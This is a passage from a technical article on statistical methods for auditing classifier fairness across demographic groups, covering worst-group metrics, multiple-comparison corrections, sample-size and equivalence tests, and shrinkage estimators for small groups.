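| Wrongly flagged harmless posts | About men | About women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| About Black people | 20 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 10% |
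| About white people | 0 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 10% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Separate reports by race and by sex can each show no gap even when every false positive is a post about Black men or white women. Kearns and colleagues found similar but less extreme patterns when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 follow-up found that common methods for making classifiers fairer often equalise results for single attributes but leave substantial gaps for combinations of them.

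Kearns and colleagues do not simply look for the highest rate. For false positives, they score each group by

violation = α × β

where α is the share of all test items that are harmless and belong to the group, and β is the distance between the group's false positive rate and the overall one. If the table above is the whole test set, each of its four groups has α = 0.25 and β = 0.10, so the violation is 0.025. A classifier passes if no group's violation exceeds a chosen limit.

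Multiplying by α makes small groups count for less. If a group's harmless posts are 1% of all items and its rate is 50 points too high, the violation is 0.005. If another group's harmless posts are 20% of all items and its rate is only three points too high, the violation is 0.006, so the second group ranks as worse off. Kearns and colleagues defend the weighting on the grounds that nobody can estimate the rates of very small groups well. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that an error is as bad for a member of a small group as for anyone else.

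The weighting also doesn't remove chance from the ranking. In the example of eight groups with the same true rate, chance alone typically gives the group with 4,000 items a violation about ten times as large as that of the group with 20, so large groups would now tend to rank worst.

With many attributes, there are too many combinations to check one by one. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfairly treated group is, in the worst case, as hard as a learning problem that computers cannot solve efficiently. In practice, ordinary prediction software can often find one. The auditor trains a model to predict, from the protected attributes alone, which harmless items the classifier will flag. If the predictions are good enough, the people they single out form a group the classifier treats differently.

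In one training method, a program repeatedly searches for the most unfairly treated group and another adjusts the classifier in response. On a dataset about communities and crime with 18 protected attributes, the method roughly equalised false positive rates across a very large family of groups, and the classifier still made useful predictions.

Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassifies, so they limit the search to groups that a reasonably simple rule on the protected attributes can define.

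### The minimax rule

When developers choose between models, the same concern for the worst-served group becomes a rule: pick the model whose highest group error rate is lowest. Researchers call this minimax group fairness. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, describe an additional condition, that no other model should be better for one group without being worse for another. Suppose 90% of the items belong to group A and 10% to group B:

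| Model | Error for A | Error for B | Overall error | Max-min gap | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 20% | 5.6% | 16 points | 20% |
| 2 | 7% | 12% | 7.5% | 5 points | 12% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 20.0% | 0 points | 20% |

Model 1 has the lowest overall error, while model 3 has the smallest gap between groups but makes things worse for A and no better for B. Under the minimax rule, the choice is model 2.

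In 10,000 items, switching from model 1 to model 2 prevents 80 errors for group B but adds 270 for group A. A supporter of minimax accepts the net increase because each member of A still faces a lower risk than each member of B. Someone who counts every error equally will find it hard to accept, and more test data would not settle the disagreement.

### Worst-group accuracy on Civil Comments

*WILDS* turned this concern into a widely used score for toxicity classifiers. It splits the comments about each of eight identities into toxic and harmless, and a model's worst-group accuracy is its lowest accuracy on any of the resulting 16 groups. This amounts to computing recall and the false positive rate for each identity and reporting the worst result. Without the split, two identities could have the same accuracy even if the model wrongly flagged harmless comments about one and missed abuse of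 the other.

The groups overlap, since a comment can mention both women and Muslims. Comments that mention none of the eight identities belong to no group. The score does not measure performance on combinations of identities, so a model could score well and still classify comments about Black women poorly.

An ordinary model got 92.2% of the test comments right and 56.0% in its worst group. Giving toxic and harmless comments equal weight in training raised the worst-group figure to 69.2% and lowered the average to 89.8%. Another method, Group DRO, trains the model to reduce its loss on whichever group is currently doing worst. With just two groups, toxic and harmless, it reached 69.1%. These are the accuracies for each identity, averaged over several training runs:

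| Identity mentioned | Harmless comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Female | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| LGBTQ | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| Christian | 92.6% | 69.2% |
| Muslim | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Other religions | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Black | 72.2% | 79.6% |
| White | 73.4% | 78.8% |

The lowest of the 16 figures is for toxic comments that mention Christians, so by this score Christians are the worst-served group. But the classifier is also most accurate on harmless comments that mention Christians. It produces the most false positives on comments that mention Black people, closely followed by those that mention white people.

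*WILDS* then tried to improve accuracy on comments that mention Black people by treating them as separate groups in training. Accuracy on those comments rose slightly, but it fell on some others, including harmless comments about LGBTQ people, and worst-group accuracy did not improve significantly. The paper also could not determine how much of the gap came from the model, because comments about some identities may be harder to judge and the people who label them may disagree more often.

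Researchers still use the score. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026), for example, compares training methods by their lowest accuracy across the same 16 groups.

### The Jigsaw competition

Google's Jigsaw unit used a softer version of the idea in 2019, when it ran a public competition to reduce bias in toxicity classifiers. More than 3,000 teams took part. The score combined several AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score from the classifier than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. It does not depend on a threshold. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, define three for each identity:

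| Name | Toxic comments | Harmless comments | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Mention the identity | Mention the identity | Trouble telling the two apart within the group |
| BPSN AUC | Do not mention it | Mention the identity | False positives for the group |
| BNSP AUC | Mention the identity | Do not mention it | False negatives for the group |

The competition covered nine identities and included only those with more than 500 comments in the test set. For each type of AUC, the organisers combined the nine values into a power mean:

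M = ( (m₁⁻⁵ + m₂⁻⁵ + … + m_N⁻⁵) / N )^(−1/5)

Each m is one identity's AUC, and N is the number of identities. Raising a small number to the power of −5 gives a large one, so the identities with the lowest AUCs dominate the sum. The final score was the average of the three power means and the AUC for all comments.

Here is the calculation for four identities with AUCs of 0.95, 0.94, 0.93 and 0.80. Raised to the power of −5, they become 1.29, 1.36, 1.44 and 3.05. The average of these is 1.786, and raising that to the power of −1/5 gives 0.890. Changing one value at a time shows how the formula behaves:

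| AUCs | Ordinary average | Power mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.80 | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.80 |
| 1.00, 0.94, 0.93, 0.80 | 0.918 | 0.898 | 0.80 |
| 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.85 | 0.918 | 0.912 | 0.85 |
| 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.60 | 0.855 | 0.749 | 0.60 |

Improving the weakest identity by 0.05 raises the power mean almost three times as much as improving the strongest by the same amount, while the ordinary average rises equally in both cases. The power mean is also less sensitive to noise than the minimum. In the first row, a small random drop in the weakest AUC lowers the minimum by the full amount but the power mean by only about half as much.

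The competition needed a single number to rank the teams, and that number combined 28 AUCs. Borkan and colleagues had warned that single metrics are likely to hide essential information.

### How reliable worst-group scores are

Marchenko and Somov tested whether an improvement in the worst-group score can be taken at face value. They compared 36 alternative prompts (written instructions) with an original one, using each to have the language model Gemma 3 12B classify comments from Civil Comments. Each of the eight identities had about 200 toxic and 200 harmless comments, so no group's score was noisier because the group was smaller. They scored each identity by averaging its accuracy on toxic comments and its accuracy on harmless ones.

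The best of the 36 prompts raised the lowest-scoring identity's score by 1.9 points. Even if none of them had been better than the original prompt, the best would have appeared to gain 2.7 points on average. Redrawing the test data also changed which identity scored lowest.

The worst-group score can also miss real improvements. In a test of toxicity detection in six languages, Amharic started out worst, and one prompt raised its accuracy by a significant 6.1 points. But German accuracy fell slightly, within the range of chance, making German the new worst language. The worst-group score therefore rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant. Marchenko and Somov recommend tracking the group that was worst at the start as well as the worst-group score.

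Marchenko and Somov also show how much the results depend on the number of groups. On a benchmark about whether one sentence contradicts another, 17 prompts had significant gains. When they divided the same examples into ten random groups and used the minimum across groups, none did. Gains for one group also may not carry over to other models. Four prompts had significantly helped the initially worst group, but when Marchenko and Somov tried them on two other language models, none of the gains remained.

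Differences in worst-group accuracy can be much larger than the variation between training runs. In *WILDS*, equal weighting raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 69.2%, while results typically varied by only one to four points between runs. The better methods scored between about 66% and 70%, so ranking them by these scores would be rash.

One remedy is to average accuracy over the few worst groups. *Stylized Meta-Album* tried choosing models by their average over the three worst. With 64 groups, this almost always gave fairer results than choosing by the single worst group or by overall accuracy.

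### A reason to collect more data

The main objection to leading with the worst-served group is that the group with the worst figure in a sample may not actually be the worst off, and selecting it for that figure probably exaggerates how badly it is served. A developer who believes the reported ranking may spend months on a problem that doesn't exist and overlook a real one in another group.

Supporters can reply that a bad figure is a reason to collect more data about that group, and that a false alarm does less harm than a disparity nobody looks into. Checking is sometimes easy. If a group's false positive rate is 15% on 20 harmless items, testing 400 new ones from that group would remove the selection effect and, if the true rate is 10%, reduce the standard error to about 1.5 percentage points.

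False negatives are more expensive to check. If 8% of comments are toxic, finding 400 toxic ones means labelling about 5,000. Civil Comments used at least ten raters per comment, which would mean about 50,000 judgements or more. Images of child abuse are also hard to check because possessing them is a crime in most countries, and OpenAI depended on a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children for access to its data. A worrying figure about such images could stay at the top of a report for a long time before anyone can check it.

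The reply also applies to groups that look fine only because they have few items. Sorting groups by the upper ends of their confidence intervals instead would be a sensible way to decide where to collect data, but a poor guide to which group the classifier serves worst. It would rank a group with no errors in 20 items, whose Wilson interval reaches 16%, above a group with a 12% error rate on 2,000 items, whose interval ends at 13.5%.

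## The case for reporting only gaps that pass a planned test

People who favour planned tests want evaluators to check gaps before publishing them. Anyone who publishes a table with Muslims ranked last or Christians ranked first is making a factual claim about how a system treats those groups, and readers may well repeat it without the group sizes. So before seeing any results, the evaluator should write down which groups to compare, which error measure to use and the smallest gap that matters.

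An evaluator who chooses what to measure after seeing the results can often find a gap or hide one. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and reported that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, responded with a different measure, the share of people rated high-risk who went on to reoffend. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, reanalysed ProPublica's data and found with 90% confidence that this share was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. Both results hold for the same people and the same software, so an evaluator who had already seen them could choose the measure that supported a preferred conclusion.

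### Confirmatory and exploratory evaluations

An exploratory evaluation, as Barocas and colleagues use the term, looks for possible disparities. Its results can suggest what to test next, but nobody should treat them as conclusive, so its design is flexible. A confirmatory evaluation is meant to settle whether a disparity exists. It needs hypotheses stated in advance, enough items from every group in roughly equal numbers, and an analysis that accounts for uncertainty.

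The evaluator also has to account for other factors that could affect performance. The US government test of face-recognition algorithms also found a higher false negative rate for Asian faces than for Black or white ones, but the groups differed in the time between the two photographs in each pair, which may explain the gap. Holding such a factor constant can hide a disparity. Poor lighting hurts face detection more for people with darker skin, so an evaluator who tests only in good light will miss the problem. Barocas and colleagues prefer to vary the factor and report each combination of group and condition separately, which takes many more test items.

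They conclude that confirmatory evaluations are most feasible when they cover a few groups and little else affects performance, and that most well-known evaluations should be seen as exploratory. Gender Shades seems to be exploratory, since its portraits had no labels for age, expression or hairstyle. A rule against publishing any exploratory results would therefore have suppressed the field's most influential finding. A milder rule seems easier to defend. It would let researchers publish exploratory figures labeled as such, but call a group "worst-served" only after a second, planned test. The 2018 re-audit came close to being such a test, because darker-skinned women were by then a pre-specified group, but it reused the first audit's photographs.

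### Aspirin and star signs

Medical researchers have long experience with unplanned subgroup searches, and their favourite warning comes from ISIS-2, a trial of treatments for suspected heart attacks. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, retells it. Aspirin clearly worked: it cut deaths in the first month by 23%. The researchers then split the 17,000 patients by star sign, looked for the signs with the least promising results and put those together:

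| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths without aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| Everyone | 804 of 8,587 | 1,016 of 8,600 |

Aspirin appeared useless for people born under Libra or Gemini. At the other end of the ranking, it appeared to halve deaths among Capricorns.

The comparison with classifiers is imperfect because skin tone or dialect can easily change how a classifier performs, whereas nobody has a good reason to think that star signs change how aspirin works. A gap between racial groups therefore deserves more belief than the same gap between star signs. But chance produces gaps of the same size in both cases, and a chance gap is much harder to recognise when it has a plausible explanation. Peto argues that, from a purely statistical viewpoint, many subgroup findings that doctors act on are no more reliable than the one about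 Libra and Gemini.

Planning subgroup analyses helps only if there are few of them. Peto would take a single planned analysis somewhat more seriously if the researchers also predicted the direction of the difference, but he warns that planning several can still produce answers that are wrong in important ways. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, asks researchers to state which subgroups they examined, why, and how many they had planned. It cites a survey of surgical trials in which 91% of the 54 reported subgroup analyses were unplanned.

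The guide also warns against concluding that two groups differ because a result is significant for one and not for the other. Aspirin had a significant effect for ten star signs taken together and no significant effect for the other two, but to show that the signs differ, the researcher has to test the difference itself. Similarly, if group A's error rate is significantly above the average and group B's is not, A and B may still have the same true rate.

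### From one test to 28

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 40 of 400 harmless items from group A (10%) and 60 of 400 from group B (15%). The usual test of the difference goes like this:

1. Assume that both groups have the same true rate. The best estimate of it is 100 of 800, or 12.5%.
2. Calculate the standard error of the difference under that assumption: √(0.125 × 0.875 × (1/400 + 1/400)) = 0.0234, or 2.34 percentage points.
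3. Divide the measured difference by it: 5 / 2.34 = 2.14.
4. Look up how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that many standard errors from zero, in either direction. This is the p-value, here about 0.03.

By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant, so this gap passes. (With only a handful of errors the approximation breaks down, and evaluators use Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability from the counts directly.)

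Eight groups give 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs to compare. If all eight have the same true rate and each pair is tested at the 5% level, the evaluator should expect 28 × 0.05 = 1.4 false alarms. These tend to cluster, because one group with an unlucky sample differs from several others at once. For groups of equal size, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 51%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so each pair needs a p-value of at most 0.05 / 28, or about 0.0018. The chance of *any* false alarm is then at most 28 × 0.0018, or about 5%, however the comparisons are related. The gap between A and B, with a p-value of 0.03, no longer passes.

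Holm's method gives the same protection and never finds fewer differences. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The limit can rise because, once the evaluator has correctly found one difference, fewer comparisons remain that could give a false alarm. Here is an example with three planned comparisons:

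| Comparison | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.012 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 |
| A and C | 0.021 | 0.0167 | 0.0250 |
| A and D | 0.040 | 0.0167 | 0.0500 |

Three differences pass under Holm's method, compared with one under Bonferroni's. The gain is smaller with 28 pairs, because Holm's second limit, 0.05 / 27, is barely above Bonferroni's 0.05 / 28. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* applies Holm's method to the gaps in its audit of a TikTok moderation classifier.

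### How many items a planned test needs

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real gap of a given size. Evaluators usually aim for 80%. The number of items needed in each group is approximately

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates, a is the number of standard errors a gap must reach to count as significant (1.96 for a single test at the 5% level) and b is 0.84 for 80% power. To tell 10% from 15%:

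n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680

After a Bonferroni correction for 28 pairs, a rises to 3.12 and n doubles. The size of the gap matters far more:

| True rates | Items per group, one planned comparison | Items per group, 28 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 12% | 3,840 | 7,690 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 1,370 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 390 |
| 10% and 30% | 60 | 120 |

The 1,370 items per group must all count toward the denominator of the rate being measured, so they must be harmless items for the false positive rate and toxic items for the false negative rate. Measuring false positives for eight groups therefore requires about 11,000 harmless items. Measuring false negatives requires more labelling. If 8% of comments are toxic, the evaluator has to label about 17,000 comments to find 1,370 toxic ones about one group, and has to do this for each of the eight groups.

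A narrower question requires fewer items. An evaluator who mainly wants to know whether a classifier treats comments about Muslims differently from comments about each of seven other groups needs only seven comparisons, which lowers the requirement from 1,370 items per group to about 1,090. If the plan names just one comparison, 680 items per group are enough. Evaluators may also get more out of the labels they have. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) describes work by Gao and Gronsbell that adds unlabelled items to the audit and estimates their missing labels statistically.

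Large gaps can pass even a strict test with few images. OpenAI's 23-point gap in recall between Black-tagged abuse images and the next-lowest racial group would be significant in a single test with about 30 images in each group. After a correction for comparing 28 pairs of groups, it would need just over 70 in each.

### Methods built for fairness audits

Regulators and researchers often judge disparities by a fixed cut-off, commonly the US four-fifths rule, under which a group's success rate should be at least 80% of the favoured group's. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that most work using such a ratio doesn't estimate how reliable the ratio is. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2018) works out how the ratio varies from sample to sample and uses this to derive a confidence interval. It does the same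 for ratios comparing a classifier's accuracy between two groups.

In a set of German credit decisions, the ratio of favorable decision rates between applicants of different origins was 0.77, below the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. But the 95% interval ran from 0.68 to 0.87, so Besse and colleagues concluded that the data did not show discrimination by that standard. In US census data, the share of women with high incomes was 0.36 times the share of men, and the interval, from 0.34 to 0.39, was entirely below 0.8. These intervals are valid for large samples of independent items and for one comparison at a time, so an evaluator comparing eight groups would still need to correct for multiple comparisons.

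Cherian and Candès distinguish two tasks in auditing many groups at once. *Certifying* a group means stating that its performance is acceptable, and *flagging* it means stating that its performance is worse than a target by more than a chosen tolerance. They consider a false certificate the more serious mistake and set a stricter standard for certifying.

The chance of issuing even one wrong certificate should stay below a set level, such as 5%. Cherian and Candès resample the test data many times and each time record the largest deviation in any group's estimate, after scaling for group size. They then make every group's margin wide enough to cover that deviation in 95% of the resamples. Unlike the Bonferroni correction, this method accounts for overlap between groups, so the margins can be narrower. It also works for some infinite collections of groups, such as all possible age ranges.

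The evaluator uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are wrong. With 50 groups and a 10% limit, the evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.002, the second with 0.004, and so on in steps of 0.10 / 50. The evaluator then finds the last p-value that is within its threshold and flags that group and all those before it.

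Cherian and Candès tested about 50 groups of COMPAS defendants, defined by race, sex and age, for false positive rates more than five percentage points above average. They flagged nearly every group under 25. Among Black defendants, the high rates were concentrated in the young, a pattern that an audit by race alone would have missed.

Both guarantees hold only for large samples. In one simulation with a 10% target, false certificates appeared in 17% of trials with 400 items and in 9.5% of trials with 1,600. In another, the method certified about 15% of the groups that should have been certified when the whole test set had 100 items, and 71% when it had 1,600. The proof for flags also assumes that the target rate is known and that either the groups do not overlap or each item is scored only as right or wrong. In simulations that broke some of these assumptions, the share of false flags still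 stayed well below the limit. Evaluators can have a computer search for groups in one half of the data and then test those groups on the other half.

Very small groups need a different test. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) compare the share of favourable decisions in one group with the share among everyone else. They use an ordinary large-sample test if each of the two decisions went to at least 30 people in the group and at least 30 outside it. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method, which starts by treating all combinations of rates as equally likely and updates this with the counts. They then draw many plausible values of the gap, take the middle 95%, and report a disparity if that range excludes zero.

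One group in the census data, girls under 18 with their race recorded as "Other", had only two people in the test set. The ordinary interval put the group's rate of high-income predictions between 20.4 and 19.2 points below everyone else's, a range of about one point, which is too narrow for a sample of two. The Bayesian interval ran from 19.0 points below to 48.8 points above. For a group of 1,522 people, the two methods gave nearly the same interval.

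Ferrara and colleagues also worked out when a group is too small for any result to be statistically significant. If 90% of all people get an unfavourable decision, a group needs at least 35 members, *all* with unfavourable decisions, before the test can show that it is disadvantaged. The probability of this happening by chance is 0.9 to the power of 35, or 2.5%, and it is too high in smaller groups. The same arithmetic applies to the top of a ranking. If the normal error rate is 10%, a group needs 35 items without a single error before an evaluator can claim that the classifier serves it better than average.

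The large-sample test limits false alarms to 5% for each group, while the Bayesian test's result depends partly on its starting assumption. Ferrara and colleagues test each group separately and describe no correction for testing many, so an evaluator who tested 40 groups with no real differences between them at the 5% level should expect about two false alarms. They also warn that auditors can hide real bias by reporting only the most favourable measure, and ask auditors to report every measure they tested.

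### When "not significant" becomes "fair"

Critics of this view worry that people will misread a result that fails the test. A trial published in 1978 tested aspirin in people who had recently had a transient ischemic attack, a brief episode resembling a stroke. Only 179 of the 585 patients were women, too few to tell whether aspirin helped them. An analysis by sex suggested that it did not, and many people accepted that conclusion. According to *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses*, US regulators approved this use of aspirin for men only and did not include women until 1998.

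Strict corrections make such misreadings more likely. Suppose the group with 20 harmless items from the earlier examples is compared with a large group whose false positive rate is 10%. After a Bonferroni correction for 28 pairs, the small group would need eight false positives, a rate of 40%, for the gap to count as significant. It would reach eight in about 3% of tests if its true rate were 20%, and in about 23% if its true rate were 30%. A report limited to significant gaps would therefore usually leave out the small group even if its true rate were three times that of the large group.

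Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, describe this as a question about the burden of proof. Their "optimist" assumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise. Their "pessimist" assumes that it is unfair until the data show that it performs well enough for every group. Suppose "well enough" means an accuracy of at least 70%. Using their formulas, and ignoring the correction for many groups as they do, a group passes with the following results:

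| Items | The optimist accepts | The pessimist accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 or more correct (55%) | 17 or more correct (85%) |
| 1,000 | 676 or more correct (67.6%) | 724 or more correct (72.4%) |

The choice of starting assumption hardly matters with 1,000 items, but it determines most verdicts with 20. The optimist's rule also favours testing on fewer items, because a model with a measured accuracy of 60% passes on 20 items and fails on 1,000. This is in tension with Himmelreich and colleagues' own condition that a fairness measure should not discourage people from collecting data. They report an experiment in which their measures did encourage data collection, but the extra data was also used to improve the model. Which assumption to start from depends on the consequences of a wrong verdict, and more statistics will not settle that.

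Supporters of planned tests can answer part of the criticism by asking evaluators to publish more than the verdict. Besse and colleagues' interval for the German credit data does not rule out that one group succeeded at only 68% of the other's rate, and a reader who sees the interval is less likely to mistake the result for proof of fairness. The evaluator can also publish the test's power to detect the smallest gap that matters. A non-significant result would offer little reassurance if the test had only a 3% chance of detecting a doubled error rate. The plan has to specify the smallest gap that matters, because power calculated from the observed gap adds no information to the p-value.

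### Showing that a gap is small

To claim that two groups get similar treatment, the evaluator has to test for that. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as a stated margin, and the data have to show that it is smaller. In practice, the evaluator calculates a confidence interval for the gap and checks whether all of it lies within the margin. The standard version uses a 90% interval. The examples here use 95%, which is slightly stricter, and a margin of five points:

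| Measured rates | Items per group | 95% interval for the gap (points) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 1,000 | 6.9 to 13.1 | The gap is larger than the margin |
| 10% and 12% | 4,000 | 0.6 to 3.4 | There is a gap, but it is smaller than the margin |
| 10% and 11% | 1,000 | −1.7 to 3.7 | Any gap is smaller than the margin |
| 10% and 15% | 100 | −4.1 to 14.1 | Unknown |

An ordinary significance test would label the first two rows "significant" and the last two "not significant", although the second and third are the two that call for the same response.

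Showing that a gap is small takes about as much data as finding one. If two groups both have a true rate of 10%, the standard test needs about 620 items from each for an 80% chance of showing that they are within five points. To claim this for all eight groups, the evaluator needs all 28 pairs to pass. The evaluator doesn't need a Bonferroni correction, because a single failure blocks the claim, but the chance of passing all 28 is lower than the chance of passing one.

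The margin is a value judgement, and a developer who sets it at ten points will find equivalence much more often than one who sets it at two. That is a strong reason to set the margin before the test, and perhaps to let someone other than the developer choose it.

An equivalence test has little power for the smallest groups. Suppose the evaluator wants to rule out a false positive rate of 15% or more. With 20 harmless items from a group, the classifier must make no errors to pass, which would happen 3.9% of the time if the true rate were 15%. If the true rate is 10%, the chance of passing is only 12%. With 100 items, the classifier can make up to eight errors, and that chance rises to 32%.

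## The case for estimating all groups together

A planned test is rarely conclusive for a group with only 20 items, so many evaluators leave such groups out or, more crudely, merge them into an "other" category. The 5,000 hospital patients in the study by Herlihy and colleagues form 32 groups by race, age and sex, and nearly half of those groups have fewer than 25 patients. Evaluators who set a minimum group size of 25 would not learn how well the system works for these smaller groups.

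People who favour estimating all groups together want every group in the report. They argue that results from the other groups are also evidence about a group's error rate, because the same classifier handled them all. If it wrongly flags about 10% of the harmless items from each of seven large groups, chance probably explains much of a 25% rate on 20 items from an eighth group. The evaluator should therefore report a figure somewhere between 10% and 25% for that group.

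### The shrinkage formula

Shrinkage moves each measured rate towards the overall rate:

estimate = B × overall rate + (1 − B) × group's measured rate

If B is 0, each group keeps its measured rate, and if B is 1, every group gets the overall rate. The best value depends on two quantities. One is s, the group's standard error. The other is t, the true spread between groups, meaning the standard deviation of their true rates. A low B lets in the sampling error of the measured rate, while a high B ignores real differences between groups. The average squared error of the estimate is

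(1 − B)² s² + B² t²

and it is smallest when

B = s² / (s² + t²)

Suppose the overall rate is 10% and t is three percentage points. The calculation below also uses the overall rate to work out s, because a small group's own rate is too unreliable for that. (Otherwise the formula would leave a group with no errors at 0%.)

| | Group with 20 items | Group with 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | 25% | 14% |
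| s², in squared points | 45 | 0.45 |
| B | 45 / (45 + 9) = 0.83 | 0.45 / (0.45 + 9) = 0.05 |
| Estimate | 12.5% | 13.8% |

The smaller group had the worse measured rate by 11 points, but after shrinkage the larger group ranks worse.

Adding 100 imaginary items with the overall error rate to each group gives the same result. The small group then has 15 errors in 120 items, which is 12.5%, and the large group has 290 in 2,100, which is 13.8%. The number 100 is p(1 − p) / t², or 0.09 / 0.0009. *MESD* (2026), a measure of whether a model's explanations are equally stable across intersectional groups, uses this method and lets the developer choose how many items to add.

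For the group with 20 items, estimating all groups together reduces the typical error from 6.7 points to 2.7. Giving this group the overall rate would already reduce the error to 3.0 points, so most of the improvement comes from the other groups' data and only 0.3 points from the group's own 20 items.

When all groups are the same size, B is the same for all of them and their order does not change. In *Shrink Responsibly*, the economists Hull and Kolesár (2026) apply shrinkage to 172 elementary school grades in a North Carolina district, ranked by how much they raise test scores. The grades had similar standard errors, so shrinkage changed whether a grade was in the top or bottom quarter for only six of them. Groups in a classifier's test set can differ in size by a factor of a hundred or more, so shrinkage can change their order much more.

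### Estimating the spread between groups

Evaluators don't know t, so they estimate it from the groups' results. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes. The overall rate and t describe the prior, which is what to expect of a group before testing it, and the prior is "empirical" because it comes from the same data. The simplest estimate of t² is the corrected variance described earlier, the variance of the measured rates minus the average squared standard error.

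This works badly with few groups. Suppose t is really three points and each group has 100 items, which makes s three points as well. By chance, the measured rates will sometimes vary no more than sampling error alone would explain, and the estimate of t is then zero:

| Number of groups | Chance that the estimate of t is zero |
|---|---|
| 4 | 32% |
| 8 | 16% |
| 40 | 0.4% |

If the estimate of t is zero, every group gets the overall rate and the report shows no disparities. The estimate can also be too high. In the example with 20 and 2,000 items, the larger group ranks worse only if t is below about four points. With eight groups of 100 items each and a true spread of three points, the estimate of t would exceed four points in about one test in five.

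Hull and Kolesár describe two refinements. One gives more weight to precisely measured groups, and the other keeps the estimate above zero. Both help, but four groups still provide very little information about how much groups differ.

### Structured regression

Simple shrinkage pulls every group's estimate towards the same number, which ignores useful information when groups share attributes. If a classifier does badly for women of every race and for older people of both sexes, an evaluator should expect it to do badly for older Hispanic women, even if the test set includes only six of them.

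Herlihy and colleagues build this into a model they call structured regression:

group's rate = base rate + race effect + age effect + sex effect + group's own term

The model can also include averages of other facts about the group, such as how often its members were in hospital the year before. The software then chooses the effects to minimise

sum over groups of (measured rate − model's rate)² / s² + λ × sum of the absolute sizes of all effects

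Dividing by s² makes large groups count for more. The second part, a lasso penalty, sets many effects to exactly zero. If λ is zero, the group's own term can fit any difference, so the model returns the raw rates. A very large λ gives all groups the same rate. The software picks λ by cross-validation. It fits the model on nine tenths of the data, checks it on the rest, and repeats this until each tenth has been used for checking.

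To measure accuracy, the researchers needed to know the true rates. They trained a model to predict which diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days, treated its results on 73,988 further admissions as the truth, and drew 20 test sets of 5,000 from them. They compared five methods on six performance measures, including the false positive and false negative rates. Structured regression, simple empirical Bayes and the James–Stein estimator (an older method that shrinks every group's estimate by the same proportion) were much more accurate than raw rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. They also beat a more elaborate Bayesian method that models the classifier's scores. Structured regression tended to do best on small groups and empirical Bayes was marginally better on large ones, but the three were close. Structured regression has the advantage of an established way to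 calculate confidence intervals. Its intervals were up to 20% narrower than the usual ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

The model can also help identify which attributes matter. The evaluator fits a simpler version and a fuller one, both without the penalty or the groups' own terms, and tests whether the fuller version fits better than chance would explain. In the hospital data, adding race, age and sex to the clinical facts clearly improved the fit for the false positive rate (p below 0.001) but not for the false negative rate (p = 0.735). Herlihy and colleagues attribute the second result to a lack of data and warn against treating it as evidence of equal performance.

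They also reanalysed speech recognition software from five companies, which made the most errors for Black men. They tested whether the combination of race and sex had an effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. When they treated all 4,282 audio clips as independent, they found such an effect. But the clips came from only 105 speakers, and when they averaged each speaker's clips first, the effect was no longer significant. The test can also give false positives. In one of four simulations with a known answer, it showed an interaction between age and race (p below 0.001), although only the number of diagnoses affected the result.

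### SureMap and data from other clients

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) starts from a similar sum of effects but shrinks them differently, using a separate spread for each type of effect. With race, sex and age there are eight spreads: one for a shift common to all groups, three for single attributes, three for pairs and one for the full combination. If the groups differ mostly by age, the age spread will be large and the method will preserve differences between age groups while shrinking the rest.

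To choose the spreads, SureMap minimises a formula that the statistician Charles Stein published in 1981. Apart from constants, it is

sum over groups of (measured rate − estimate)² / s² + 2 × sum over groups of how far the estimate moves when the group's measured rate moves by one point

The first part is small when the estimates stay near the measured rates. The second part penalizes estimates that follow those rates too closely, since the measured rates contain noise. On average, the total tracks the real error of the estimates, even though nobody knows the true rates. The evaluator can therefore tune the method without splitting a small test set.

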